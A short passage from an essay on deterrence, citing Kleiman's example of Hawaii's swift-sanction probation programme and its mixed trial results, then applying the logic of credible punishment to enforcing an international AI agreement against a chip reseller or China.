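Kleiman's favourite example was a programme in Hawaii that promptly jailed people on probation for a few days every time they failed a drug test. In a randomised trial, participants were 55% less likely than others on probation to be arrested for a new crime within a year. A later trial in four places on the American mainland found no general reduction in reoffending, so even a well-designed programme of this kind may not work elsewhere.

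The larger difficulty for an AI agreement is that the argument assumes the coalition could punish either state. If A is a chip reseller and B is China, A's obedience frees inspectors and prosecutors, but it doesn't make the coalition more willing to lose its supply of Chinese rare earths. Putting China at the top of the list would avoid this problem only if China already believed that the coalition would punish it.
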